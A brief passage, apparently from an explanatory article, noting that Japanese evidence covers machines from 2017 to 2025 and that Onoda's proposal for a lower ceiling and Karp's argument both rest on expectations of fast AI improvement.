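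Most of the evidence from Japan concerns machines from 2017 to 2025, and AI has improved quickly since then. Onoda's proposal for a lower ceiling rests on the same expectation as Karp's argument, and both could prove right in ten years.
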